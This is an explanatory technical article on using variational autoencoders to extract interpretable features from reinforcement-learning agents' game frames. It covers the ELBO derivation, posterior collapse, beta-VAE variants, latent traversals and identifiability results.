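# Variational autoencoders for extracting interpretable features from an agent's observations without human labels

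## Agents, observations and features without labels

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a neural network that learns to compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from that list. It needs no labels because it is trained to reproduce its own input. In reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and reward, researchers train VAEs on the video frames the program receives. They interpret the numbers as features of the scene, such as the position of a paddle or the number of blocks left on the screen. They hope to learn something about how the program perceives its surroundings without having to specify the features in advance.

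### An agent playing Breakout

An agent is a program that receives observations and chooses actions. *Unsupervised Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Botteghi, Poel and Brune, 2022), a review of more than 100 publications, describes the usual cycle, in which the agent acts on an environment, receives a reward (a single number that scores the consequences), and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over the long run.

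The Atari game Breakout is a convenient example because it is simple and common in this literature. According to the Farama Foundation's *Breakout* documentation, the player moves a paddle to hit a ball into a wall of bricks at the top of the screen. The player has five lives and four actions: do nothing, fire (which serves the ball), move right and move left. Each destroyed brick earns points according to its colour. Researchers run the game in an emulator, a program that imitates the old console. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) introduced an interface that gives the agent one screen at a time, 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and typically uses the change in score between frames as the reward.

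The screen is the agent's observation, the raw input at one moment. It differs from the state of the game, which is everything that determines what happens next. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained one network design on Breakout and six other games. Their agent had no access to the emulator's internal state, only to the pixels, the reward, a signal that the game had ended and the set of possible actions. They point out that a single screen doesn't show the full state. In Breakout, a still frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so two different states can produce the same picture. The network's input was therefore a stack of the last four frames, each cropped and reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels.

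A policy is the function that turns an observation into an action. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers usually represent it as a neural network because networks perform well, but that people find these policies hard to interpret, especially when the input is an image. For example, the network in the agent that Mnih and colleagues built estimates the future reward for each available action, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. The network computes these estimates from pixels through several layers of numbers, none of which is labelled "ball" or "paddle".

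### Many pixels, few factors

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) shrinks each frame to 64 by 64 colour pixels before passing it to a VAE, and others have copied this design. With three colour values per pixel, each frame is 12,288 numbers. By comparison, the Atari 2600 console that runs Breakout has only 128 bytes of memory. A person looking at a Breakout frame of this size would say that the paddle is left of centre, the ball is halfway up on the right, and about half the blocks are gone. The paddle's position, the ball's position and the number of blocks left are factors, which are properties of the scene that vary between images.

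The number of factors in Breakout depends on how the game is described. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) used commented source code for 22 games to identify which bytes of memory hold which variables. Their list for Breakout has 35 variables: one for the paddle's position, two for the ball's, one for the score or lives display, and 31 miscellaneous ones, such as whether a given block still exists. A human player would more likely think of the blocks as a single quantity, the number remaining. Both descriptions are accurate, and the image alone gives no reason to prefer one.

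The direct way to get named features out of a network is to train it on labelled frames. Ye and colleagues study a version of this in which the network first predicts human-chosen concepts from the image, then picks an action from those concepts alone. The standard training method needs concept labels for every state the agent meets, often millions or billions of them. Human labellers cannot label that many, and they make mistakes when tired. Using a vision-language model (a system that answers questions about images) is also expensive at that volume.

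The number of labels can be reduced, though. Ye and colleagues designed their training scheme to need fewer, and it works with at most 5,000 in the more complex environments they tried. But even when labels are easy to get, someone must choose the list of concepts before training starts. Ye and colleagues use seven concepts for the game Pong and eight for Boxing, while Anand and colleagues, drawing on the source code, list six variables for Pong and seven for Boxing. The lists differ even though both games are simple. If an agent relies on something outside the list, a network trained on that list has no way to show it. Labels for a game can at least be read from its memory, but a car's camera comes with no such record, and Ye and colleagues name autonomous driving as a domain that does not supply concept labels by itself.

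Learning features without labels would avoid both the cost of labeling and the need to list the features in advance, but it introduces an assumption. *From Pixels to Factors* (2025), which proposes a way to recover the variables an agent can control, notes that some methods train a feature extractor before using any reward and simply assume that the resulting variables will help with decisions.

### Latent vectors: interpretable against disentangled

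A VAE compresses an image into a short list of numbers called the latent vector, and each entry in it is a latent dimension. The VAE has two halves: an encoder, which produces the vector from the image, and a decoder, which turns a vector back into an image. Ha and Schmidhuber used 32 dimensions for a car-racing game and 64 for a shooting game, so in the racing game the vector has one number for every 384 in the original image. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes the amount of information the vector carries.

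Nothing so far guarantees that a dimension is interpretable. To check, people usually do a latent traversal, in which they change one dimension in small steps, hold the rest fixed, and look at the images the decoder produces. If only the paddle moves, sliding from left to right, the natural label for that dimension is "paddle position".

Two terms describe this outcome, and writers often use them interchangeably. "Disentangled" describes how the vector matches the scene. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which each latent dimension encodes a single factor rather than a mixture of factors, as in an entangled representation. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) uses a causal version, in which a dimension meant to encode the ball's height should keep the same value when we fix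 the height and force everything else in the scene to change.

Marconato and colleagues argue that a representation is interpretable only to the extent that the particular person receiving it can understand it. For example, the word "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but gibberish to a patient. Interpretability therefore cannot be measured from the vector and the scene alone.

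A dimension can be disentangled without being interpretable, or the reverse. For example, a dimension might depend only on the ball's horizontal position but assign its values in scrambled order, so that neighbouring positions get very different numbers. It would satisfy the causal definition of disentanglement, but nobody could read it. Marconato and colleagues conclude that disentanglement is not enough and propose a stronger requirement, alignment between the machine's representation and the concepts a person already has. Conversely, a skilled Breakout player keeps the paddle under the ball, so a VAE might encode both positions in one dimension. A person who watched a traversal of that dimension could easily name it, say as "which side the play is on", but it combines two factors that a player can separate at any time by steering the wrong way.

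In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out that disentanglement scores require the true factors, which researchers generally know only for images they generated themselves. They also knew of no earlier work that had compared these scores with what people understand. A high score is therefore evidence that the features match a list of factors, but to claim that the features are interpretable, researchers also need to test them with people.

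### The input VAE and the separate VAE

There are two ways to connect a VAE to an agent, and they license very different conclusions.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 runs of a car-racing game in which the agent acted at random, and trained a VAE on the frames. A second network learned to predict the next latent vector from the current one and the action. The policy, a controller with only 867 parameters, received the latent vector and the second network's running summary instead of the pixels. This is an input VAE, so all information about the current frame reaches the controller through the latent vector. If the same design were used for Breakout and the encoder left out the ball, the policy could only guess the ball's position from earlier frames.

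Takagi, Tabalba and colleagues (2024), in *Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a VAE on frames from recorded play of Breakout and other games, by agents that another research group had already trained. They used it to chart each agent's play for non-experts. They describe this as extracting "interpretable series of features without human supervision", but acknowledge that in practice some dimensions will have no meaning. The VAE is not connected to the agent's network, though both process the frames.

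A separate VAE can therefore misrepresent what the agent perceives, either by dropping something the agent depends on or by keeping something it ignores, such as the score at the top of the screen. The two networks may also receive different inputs. Takagi and colleagues followed the VAE architecture of Ha and Schmidhuber, which takes one colour frame of 64 by 64 pixels, whereas one of the agents in their collection was of the type that Mnih and colleagues introduced, which takes four grey frames at a finer resolution. The agent's input therefore contains the ball's motion, which the VAE's input lacks, but no colour.

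Anand and colleagues collected some of their training frames with an agent that chose its actions at random, and trained several networks on them, including a VAE. If one dimension of such a VAE followed the paddle, it would describe the frames and not the agent's perception. The agent had no perception of the paddle, since its choices did not depend on the screen at all.

A separate VAE is still informative about behaviour. The policy determines which frames appear, so an agent that tunnels through the side of the wall produces a different sequence of latent vectors from one that chips away at the bottom row. Takagi and colleagues mostly keep to claims of this sort, since they want viewers to infer an agent's behaviour patterns. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025), a student preprint, goes further. Pandev trained five agents on the platform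 game CoinRun, trained a separate VAE on the frames from each, and treated sharper reconstructions as a sign of a stronger internal representation in the agent. That inference is unsound because sharpness depends on how well the VAE compressed one collection of frames. An agent that keeps revisiting the same few places could produce frames that are easy to reconstruct while having a poor internal representation.

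This distinction resembles a standard one in research on explainable agents. *TREX* (2026), a paper on explaining agents through their trajectories, divides methods into intrinsic ones, which build the agent from parts that people can understand, and post-hoc ones, which apply a separate method to an agent after its training. The separate VAE is clearly post-hoc, though unusual in that it never uses the agent's network. The input VAE fits the intrinsic group less neatly because, although it is part of the agent, nobody has ensured that a person can understand the vector.

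### Presence, separation and use

The claim that an agent's VAE "has learned the position of the ball" could mean any of three things, each of which needs a different test.

To test whether a latent vector contains a fact such as the ball's position, researchers usually train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the fact from the vector. Anand and colleagues built their benchmark for this purpose and state that they measure only how well a linear transformation can recover each factor. The probe needs labelled frames even though the VAE's training did not, but far fewer than supervised training would need. Researchers can run this test on both an input VAE and a separate VAE.

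A probe may combine all the dimensions at once, so it can recover the ball's position even when that position is spread across twenty of them. Someone running latent traversals on that vector would never find a dimension that moves only the ball. Anand and colleagues name disentanglement as a separate way of judging a representation and leave it aside. It matters here because most explanations of this kind rely on naming individual dimensions, which assumes that the representation is disentangled.

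*Does the agent use the fact?* The answers to the other questions don't settle this. Ha and Schmidhuber concede that a VAE trained by itself may encode parts of the observation that are irrelevant to the task, since unsupervised training has no information about what will be useful. With an input VAE, a researcher can change only the entry that encodes the ball and see whether the policy picks a different action. With a separate VAE, the same change has no effect on the agent because the policy never receives the vector, so the researcher has to examine the agent's network or alter the frames it receives.

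## How a variational autoencoder learns a latent vector from images

The contents of a latent vector depend on the training objective. Two papers introduced the training method at about the same time. Kingma and Welling (2013) named the variational autoencoder in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra (2014) developed nearly the same algorithm while working on probabilistic models with many layers, in *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models*. Each paper describes the other as independent work.

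### One training step

A researcher might want to compress a large set of recorded Breakout frames, each 64 by 64 pixels in colour, into ten latent dimensions. Each of the many thousands of training steps starts with a random batch of frames; Kingma and Welling used 100 at a time. For each frame, the encoder outputs a mean (μ) and a standard deviation (σ) for every latent dimension. These twenty numbers describe a cloud of possible latent vectors, centred on the means and wider in the dimensions where σ is larger.

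The program then draws one latent vector at random from the cloud, and the decoder turns it into a full frame of 12,288 numbers. The program computes a score with a reconstruction term that is higher when the decoded frame is closer to the original. The KL term subtracts an amount that grows as the frame's cloud departs from a reference cloud, which is the same for every frame. The program then computes the gradient of the score, which is how much the score would change with a small change to each weight in the two networks. It moves every weight slightly in the direction that raises the score and starts again with new frames.

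The networks can be quite small. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) describes an encoder with four convolutional layers, which scan the image with small filters, followed by two fully connected layers of 256 units and a last layer that outputs ten means and ten log spreads. The decoder has the same layers in reverse order.

No step in the training loop uses a label, reward or action, so the agent affects the result only through the frames its play produced.

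### The evidence lower bound

The score comes from a statistical model of how images arise. Kingma and Welling assume a process with two steps. The first draws a latent vector z from a fixed distribution p(z), the prior, and the second draws an image x from a distribution p(x|z), which the decoder computes from z. The prior is normally a standard Gaussian, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension. A good model assigns high probability to the recorded frames, and the probability of one frame is

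p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz

This integral runs over every possible latent vector, and no one can compute it exactly when the decoder is a neural network. Estimating it by sampling latent vectors from the prior would be too slow, because almost all of them decode to frames that look nothing like the observed frame.

The encoder gets around this by concentrating on the latent vectors that could plausibly have produced the frame. Write q(z|x) for its cloud. Multiplying and dividing by q(z|x) inside the integral turns it into an average, E, over latent vectors drawn from the cloud:

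log p(x) = log E( p(x|z) p(z) / q(z|x) )

The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. Moving the logarithm inside therefore gives a lower bound:

log p(x) ≥ E( log p(x|z) ) − E( log q(z|x) − log p(z) )

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The first average is the reconstruction term. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution over latent vectors departs from the prior and is never negative.

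Kingma and Welling also show that the gap between a frame's log-probability and the ELBO is exactly the KL divergence between q(z|x) and p(z|x), the distribution of latent vectors that the decoder implies for that frame. Raising the ELBO can therefore make the recorded frames more probable, bring q(z|x) closer to p(z|x), or both. The ELBO is an objective for modelling images, and nothing in its derivation requires a latent dimension to be meaningful to a person, so any interpretable features are a by-product.

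Rezende and colleagues point out that a trained encoder finds the latent variables behind a data point in a single pass through the network, whereas older methods ran a separate search for each data point. An input VAE depends on that speed because the policy needs a new latent vector for every frame of the game.

### Sampling without losing the gradient

Drawing the latent vector at random makes the encoder hard to train. The decoder's weights are easy to adjust, because the latent vector is a fixed input once it has been drawn. The encoder's weights affect the reconstruction only by setting the distribution that the vector is drawn from. If a random number generator returns 1.2, that number alone is not enough to work out how the result would have changed had the mean been slightly higher. Derivatives of the score therefore can't be passed back through the draw to the encoder.

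There is an older estimator that avoids differentiating through the draw, by weighting each sample's score according to how a change in the weights would alter the sample's probability. Kingma and Welling reject it as impractical because its estimates vary too much from draw to draw. Their alternative, now known as the reparameterisation trick, is to compute the sample as

z = μ + σ ε

where ε is a random number from a standard Gaussian. All the randomness is now in ε, which doesn't depend on any weight. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*, a 2026 primer (*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*), describes the result as a "differentiable transformation of parameter-free noise".

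For example, if the mean is 1, the spread is 0.5 and the draw is ε = 0.4, then z = 1.2. Raising the mean by 0.01 raises z by 0.01, and raising the spread by 0.01 raises z by 0.004. The program can compute how the decoder's score changes with z, multiply by these rates, and pass the gradient back to the encoder. Rezende and colleagues derive the same rule for Gaussians, and another that uses second derivatives. They prefer the first rule for training because the computation the other needs grows with the cube of the number of latent dimensions.

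The gradient is still noisy because it is estimated from random draws. Kingma and Welling found that one draw per frame is enough when the batch is as large as 100. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect of this noise on a simplified VAE whose encoder and decoder are both linear, which allows the exact gradient to be computed. On 1,000 images of handwritten digits, training with sampled gradients was slower and ended at a worse ELBO than training with exact ones.

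### The cost of a dimension in nats

When the prior and the encoder's cloud are both Gaussian, the KL term needs no sampling. Kingma and Welling give it in closed form, and for each dimension it comes to

KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The result is in nats, a unit of information like the bit but based on natural logarithms. The answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question carries 0.69 nats. For a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.5, the formula gives ½ (1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.39), or 0.82 nats, of which 0.50 comes from moving the mean away from 0 and 0.32 from narrowing the spread. For a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, it gives zero. A dimension with those values for every frame carries no information about the frame, because the decoder receives a random number from the same distribution whatever the frame shows.

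Burgess and colleagues explain the trade-off by treating each dimension as a noisy communication channel. To send information, the encoder must give different frames different means or narrow the spread around them, and both raise the KL term. For example, the encoder could use one dimension to signal which side the paddle is on, with a mean of −1 for left, +1 for right, and a spread of 0.5 for both. A decoder that used only the sign of the sampled number would be right about 98 per cent of the time. The KL term for that dimension would be 0.82 nats per frame, although the paddle's side carries at most 0.69 nats of information.

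The KL term is therefore only an upper limit on the information that a dimension carries. A dimension with a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.5 for every frame would also have a KL term of 0.82 nats but would carry no information. Training tends to move such a dimension back to a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, which reduces its KL term to zero without losing information.

Trained networks show a sharp division between dimensions that carry information and dimensions that don't. The code repository *disentangled vae* contains a replication of the work by Burgess and colleagues on dSprites, a set of images of simple white shapes on a black background. Five of the replication's ten dimensions have variances (squared spreads) below 0.004, and the other five have variances of about 0.9. By the formula above, the smallest variance, 0.0002, gives a penalty of at least 3.8 nats per image, while a variance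 of 0.92 gives a penalty of about 0.002 nats if the mean stays near zero.

### Pixel noise and the reconstruction term

The reconstruction term is the logarithm of p(x|z), the probability that the decoder assigns to the true image. To compute it, researchers must choose a form for that probability. Kingma and Welling treat each pixel of a black-and-white image as a coin toss, with the decoder giving the probability y that the pixel is white. The log-probability of a pixel with value x is then x log y + (1 − x) log(1 − y), the negative of the cross-entropy loss used to train classifiers. Some researchers apply the same formula to grey or colour images by treating intensities between 0 and 1 as probabilities.

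The other common choice is a Gaussian around each predicted pixel value x̂, with a standard deviation s that represents pixel noise. For an image with D pixel values,

−log p(x|z) = (1 / 2s²) Σ (x − x̂)² + D log s + constant

With s fixed, only the first part depends on the networks. It is the squared error between the image and its reconstruction, divided by 2s². *Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders* (Rybkin, Daniilidis and Levine, 2020) shows that training with plain squared error therefore means implicitly assuming a particular noise level. Lucas and colleagues note that many public VAE implementations fix s² at 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this means treating random errors that span the whole range from black to white as normal. Getting one pixel completely wrong then adds 0.5 nats to the loss, compared with 50 nats when s is 0.1.

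Training favors encoding a fact about the scene only when doing so reduces the reconstruction loss by more than it increases the KL term. For a small object such as a ball, this depends on how many pixels the object changes. A later section gives the calculation.

Multiplying the whole objective by s² leaves its best solution unchanged and turns the loss into half the squared error plus s² times the KL term. Assuming more pixel noise therefore penalizes information in the latent vector more heavily. A constant weight β on the KL term, which the next sections discuss, has the same effect on the networks as a fixed pixel variance of s² = β. (Rybkin and colleagues print β/2 in their text, but their equations give β.) This equivalence holds only while s is fixed. *Beta-Sigma VAE* (2024) argues that β and the noise level are different parameters, since a decoder with the best possible noise level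 still has a β of 1, and proposes learning the noise and setting β separately.

Rybkin and colleagues propose setting the noise from the data instead. The value of s² that maximises the likelihood is the average squared error, so the program can recompute it for every batch. With this method they got the best sample images at β = 1, without tuning. They leave open using a different β to get better-separated features.

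They also warn that an implementation detail makes published settings hard to compare. The ELBO sums the error over all pixels and the KL over all latent dimensions, but common code averages each. For a frame of 12,288 values and a latent vector of 32, averaging makes the KL term 384 times heavier relative to the reconstruction term, so two researchers who both report a β of 1 may have weighted the KL term very differently.

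The form of the reconstruction term can also affect which features reach the latent vector. In *Interpretable representation learning of quantum data enabled by probabilistic variational autoencoders*, de Schoulepnikoff, Muñoz-Gil and colleagues (2025) trained VAEs on simulated measurements of a chain of 20 quantum spins, each of which reads as up or down. A VAE trained to reproduce each measurement exactly captured the phases that differ in average magnetisation, but missed a phase that shows up only in correlations between spins. A second VAE, whose decoder predicted the probability of each spin from the ones before it, captured that phase as well. The two VAEs differed in both decoder and loss, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. But it illustrates why a pattern is unlikely to appear in the latent vector if encoding it does not improve the reconstruction term.

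### Posterior collapse

Encoding information in a latent dimension improves the training objective only if it raises the reconstruction term by more than it raises the KL penalty. Otherwise, the best setting for that dimension is a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every image, and the decoder learns to ignore it. This is called posterior collapse because the encoder's distribution is known as the posterior. It can affect some or all dimensions.

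Some collapse is useful, and de Schoulepnikoff and colleagues rely on it to count the hidden variables in their physical systems. In the spin chain above, one dimension remained active and the rest collapsed, as they expected, since a single quantity describes all the phases of that system. Kingma and Welling found that extra latent dimensions did not cause overfitting, which they attribute to the same term that causes collapse.

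The harm comes when collapse removes something that matters, such as the ball in an input VAE for Breakout.

Lucas and colleagues count a latent dimension as collapsed if its KL term is below 0.01 nats for at least 99 per cent of images. They trained VAEs with 200 latent dimensions on handwritten digits, fixing the pixel variance at a different value for each model. They had first rescaled the pixel values to a wider range, so these variances are not comparable with those for pixels between 0 and 1.

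| Fixed pixel variance | Dimensions collapsed | Average KL term (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 29 |
| 1 | 27% | 125 |
| 0.1 | 3% | 369 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 696 |

The ELBO was highest at a variance of 1 and much worse at 0.1, so less collapse did not mean a better model of the data. The relationship between variance and collapse was less regular on photographs of faces, where 3 per cent of dimensions collapsed at a variance of 1 but 33 per cent at 0.1. Letting the network learn the variance didn't prevent collapse. On the digits, the learned variance always ended between about 1.2 and 1.3, but the share of collapsed dimensions ranged from 23 to 74 per cent, depending on the initial variance.

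*Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders* (2023) gives two widely held explanations for collapse: the KL term pushes the encoder towards the prior, and a powerful decoder can assign high probability to the images without using the latent vector. For example, a decoder that predicts each pixel from those already drawn could complete the brick wall in Breakout largely by continuing the pattern. Rybkin and colleagues mention this risk for such decoders.

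Lucas and colleagues argue that these explanations are incomplete. They prove that, in a linear VAE, the ELBO has no extra local optima beyond those of the likelihood itself, so the collapsed solutions don't come from the KL term alone. In the linear case, collapse depends on how much the images vary along each direction in pixel space compared with the pixel noise. If the variance λ along a direction is greater than the noise variance s², the corresponding latent dimension has a squared spread of s²/λ. A direction with four times as much variance as the noise therefore has a spread of 0.5, and its KL term averages 0.69 nats. A direction with no more variance than the noise has a spread of 1 and a KL term of zero, so it has collapsed, and the model treats the variation along it as noise.

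Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*. They find that complete collapse occurs when the decoder's variance exceeds the largest variance of the data along any direction (the largest eigenvalue of its covariance matrix). They describe the change as abrupt, like a phase transition in physics. Both results suggest that researchers should check the assumed pixel noise before concluding that an encoder has found nothing.

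A common remedy for collapse is to start with no KL term and gradually raise its weight to 1, but Lucas and colleagues found that dimensions usually collapse again once training returns to the ordinary ELBO. Another, "free bits", ignores a dimension's KL term when it is below a small threshold, and reportedly makes training less stable. *λ-VAE* (2026) proposes a further remedy but still treats collapse as an open problem. It reports that the dimensions polarise as collapse begins, and that this drives further collapse.

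### The beta weight and the capacity schedule

Higgins et al. (2017), in *Beta-VAE*, changed the ELBO by a single constant:

E( log p(x|z) ) − β KL

With β = 1 this is the ordinary VAE. With β = 4, the penalty for the paddle signal described earlier would be 3.3 nats instead of 0.8. Researchers use a β above 1 because it often produces latent vectors in which single dimensions match single factors, but the reconstruction is blurrier because less information gets through. The authors suggest choosing β with the help of a small number of labels or, where there are none, by "heuristic visual inspection". In the second case, people keep the setting whose results look best to them, so human judgement enters even though the training uses no labels.

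Burgess and colleagues later tried to explain why a heavier KL term should have this effect. They trained two networks on images of a blurred dot on a black background, which varied only in the dot's horizontal and vertical positions. The ordinary VAE spread these two positions across four dimensions, and small changes in a dimension sometimes made the dot jump or appear twice. With β = 150, the network used two dimensions and the dot moved smoothly.

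Their explanation starts from the overlap between clouds. A heavy KL term makes the clouds wide and pushes them together, so the decoder often receives a latent vector that could have come from several images. Confusing these images adds the least reconstruction error when they look alike. Training therefore favors placing similar images next to each other, which explains the smooth movement of the dot.

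The proposed explanation for why each factor gets its own dimension is that factors differ in how much they improve reconstruction. Smoothness alone doesn't explain it, since a smooth map remains smooth when rotated. On dSprites, drawing a shape a few pixels from its true position loses most of the achievable likelihood, so the first nats of information encode position. As more information becomes available, greater precision in position brings smaller gains, until using the next nat to encode size improves reconstruction more. Position and size then need different levels of precision, and therefore different spreads. The encoder outputs a separate spread for each dimension but no correlations between dimensions, so it can only give two factors different precision by putting them in different dimensions.

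To test this account, Burgess and colleagues built a simplified model that received the true factors of dSprites, added a learned amount of noise to each, and had to reconstruct the image. They raised the total KL allowance from 0.5 to 25 nats during training. Below 5 nats, the model kept only the horizontal and vertical positions and split the allowance equally between them. It added size at around 6 nats, followed by shape and then rotation, and at 23.8 nats the reconstructions showed all of them. This supports the claim that the model encodes factors in order of how much they improve reconstruction. It can't show that an encoder would find the factors by itself, because the model received them already separated.

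Horizontal and vertical position are worth the same precision, so the argument from different spreads gives no reason to prefer the horizontal and vertical axes over the two diagonals. The linear VAE that Lucas and colleagues analysed has the same limit. Its untilted clouds make each dimension settle on one principal component of the images (a direction of greatest variation in pixel space), but only when the components differ in variance. Even then, these components need not match anything in the scene. The next section discusses whether any objective can guarantee separation from unlabelled images.

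Burgess and colleagues turned their account into a training method, which replaces the fixed β with a target that rises during training:

E( log p(x|z) ) − γ | KL − C |

C is the target for the total KL term, in nats, and γ is a large constant (1,000 in the experiments) that keeps the actual KL close to the target. On dSprites, C rose from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps. Early in training, the network can encode only the factor that most improves reconstruction. As C rises, it adds other factors while the earlier ones stay in the same dimensions. On a coloured version of dSprites, separate dimensions controlled vertical position, horizontal position, size, shape and rotation, three more controlled colour, and two were unused. The reconstructions were hard to tell from the originals by eye. The paper's evidence consists of pictures. A later section covers scores computed from known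 factors.

For game frames, the order in which factors enter the latent vector probably matters more than the final image quality. Factors that change more pixels enter earlier, so one that changes few pixels will enter late or not at all, however important it is to the agent. In Breakout, the target C effectively sets how many factors enter.

### Splitting the KL term

Increasing β penalises the whole KL term more heavily, although only part of it concerns separating factors. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, showed that the KL term, averaged over a dataset's images, is exactly the sum of three parts.

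The first part is the mutual information between the image and the latent vector, or how much the vector reveals about which image the encoder received. The second is the total correlation, which measures how strongly the dimensions depend on one another across the dataset and is zero when they are independent. The third compares each dimension's overall distribution with the prior. The wasteful dimension described earlier, with a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.5 for every image, adds nothing to the first two parts, so all of its 0.82 nats fall in the third.

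In the notation of Chen and colleagues, with n standing for the image and q(z) for the encoder's clouds averaged over the dataset,

average KL = I(z; n) + KL( q(z) ‖ Π q(zⱼ) ) + Σ KL( q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ) )

A large β also reduces the first part, which removes information that the latent vector needs. Chen and colleagues propose beta-TCVAE, which leaves the first and third parts at their usual weight and multiplies only the total correlation by β. The total correlation depends on q(z), and computing q(z) exactly would require running the whole dataset through the encoder at every step. They instead estimate it from each batch with weighted sampling, which introduces a known bias. Another group independently proposed an equivalent objective and used an extra network to estimate the total correlation.

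In the beta-TCVAE experiments, high values of β harmed the ordinary beta-VAE but continued to improve beta-TCVAE's separation scores. Removing the mutual-information penalty made no significant difference, which suggests that the penalty on total correlation accounts for most of the improvement. *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) still calls the role of the mutual-information term controversial.

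Penalising dependence between dimensions makes sense if the factors are independent in the data, as they are in dSprites, which contains every combination of its factors. But a skilled Breakout agent keeps the paddle near the ball, so their horizontal positions are strongly correlated in its frames. If each position had its own dimension and the two followed a joint Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9, the total correlation would be 0.83 nats per frame, before multiplying by β. A network could avoid that penalty by using one dimension for the approximate horizontal position of both objects and another for how far the paddle lags behind the ball. Those two quantities are nearly independent and easy to understand, but neither is the paddle's position. The penalty favours features that are independent in the frames, and which features those are depends on how the agent played.

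### Latent traversal

Researchers usually inspect what a trained model has learned with latent traversals. Burgess and colleagues start each one from the latent vector of a real image, step one dimension from −3 to 3, and show the decoded images in a row. The standard Gaussian prior rarely produces values outside this range. They order the rows by average KL term, so the dimensions carrying the most information come first. Collapsed dimensions come last, and all the images in each of their rows look the same.

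Someone then has to look at each row and name it. In the replication on GitHub, the labels for the five active dimensions are "Pos X", "Pos Y", "Rotation", "Rotation?" and "Scale?". The person writing the labels was unsure about two of them, even though dSprites has a short, published list of factors. For images of chairs rendered from 3D computer models, Burgess and colleagues say it is unclear what the separate dimensions should correspond to. They describe the changes they see as ones that people "might identify intuitively", such as viewing angle, size and leg style. Chen and colleagues regard traversals as qualitative illustrations and note that quantitative measures were still at an early stage.

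The name can also be wrong in ways the pictures don't show. Each row starts from one image, and a dimension that moves the paddle in that frame may do something else in another. Some combinations in the row may never have occurred in the data, such as a ball at the far left with the paddle at the far right, but the decoder will still produce an image for them. A traversal also tests only the decoder. To check whether the encoder's value for that dimension responds only to the paddle, researchers need frames in which they know the paddle's position. Burgess and colleagues had generated their own images of the dot, so they could check this by plotting the encoder's mean for every position.

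Recent work has tried to make this reading less dependent on one person's judgment. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) proposes a numerical score based on traversals, but still describes interpretation as a significant challenge when the true factors are unknown. The order of the dimensions is also arbitrary, so if a researcher trains the same network twice on the same frames, the paddle may be in dimension 4 the first time and dimension 7 the second. The method therefore matches dimensions across runs before combining their results.

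## Theory: can unlabelled images determine separate, meaningful features?

Whether the training objective can fix what each latent dimension means is a question of identifiability. A model is identifiable if only one setting of its parameters can produce a given distribution of images. In symbols, for any two settings θ and θ′,

p_θ(x) = p_θ′(x) for every image x ⇒ θ = θ′

If a VAE met this condition and matched the distribution of the frames perfectly, it would also find the variables that generated them. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) prove in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* that no VAE meets the condition if its prior is the same for every image, as it is in all the VAEs described above.

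### Rotating the paddle and the ball

Suppose a game has only two factors, the horizontal position p of the paddle and the horizontal position b of the ball. Suppose also that they are independent and that each follows a standard Gaussian. The true decoder D draws a frame from these two numbers. Now define two new variables by turning the plane through 45 degrees:

a = (p + b) / √2  and  c = (b − p) / √2

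The variables a and c each have variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is half the variance of b minus half the variance of p, which is zero. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so a and c are again two independent standard Gaussians.

A second decoder can undo the rotation and then draw the frame exactly as D would:

D′(a, c) = D( (a − c)/√2, (a + c)/√2 )

D and D′ produce the same frames with the same probabilities, so no collection of frames, however large, can be evidence for one over the other. Their latent vectors mean different things, though. Neither a nor c is the paddle's position, since moving only the paddle one unit to the right raises a by 0.71 and lowers c by 0.71. Traversing a would move both objects across the screen together, and traversing c would move them in opposite directions.

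### The impossibility theorem

A reader might blame the Gaussian, whose round cloud looks the same from every angle. If the two positions were uniform, their joint distribution would fill a square, and a rotated square is easy to notice. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that this doesn't help. Their theorem takes any latent vector z with d > 1 independent dimensions, so that p(z) = Π p(zᵢ). It then guarantees infinitely many one-to-one functions f, from the range of z onto itself, with two properties:

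∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, at almost every point u

P(z ≤ u) = P(f(z) ≤ u) for every u

The first property means that changing any single entry of z changes every entry of f(z), so the two vectors are completely entangled. The second means that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z. A decoder that first applies the inverse of f to f(z) will therefore reproduce the original images.

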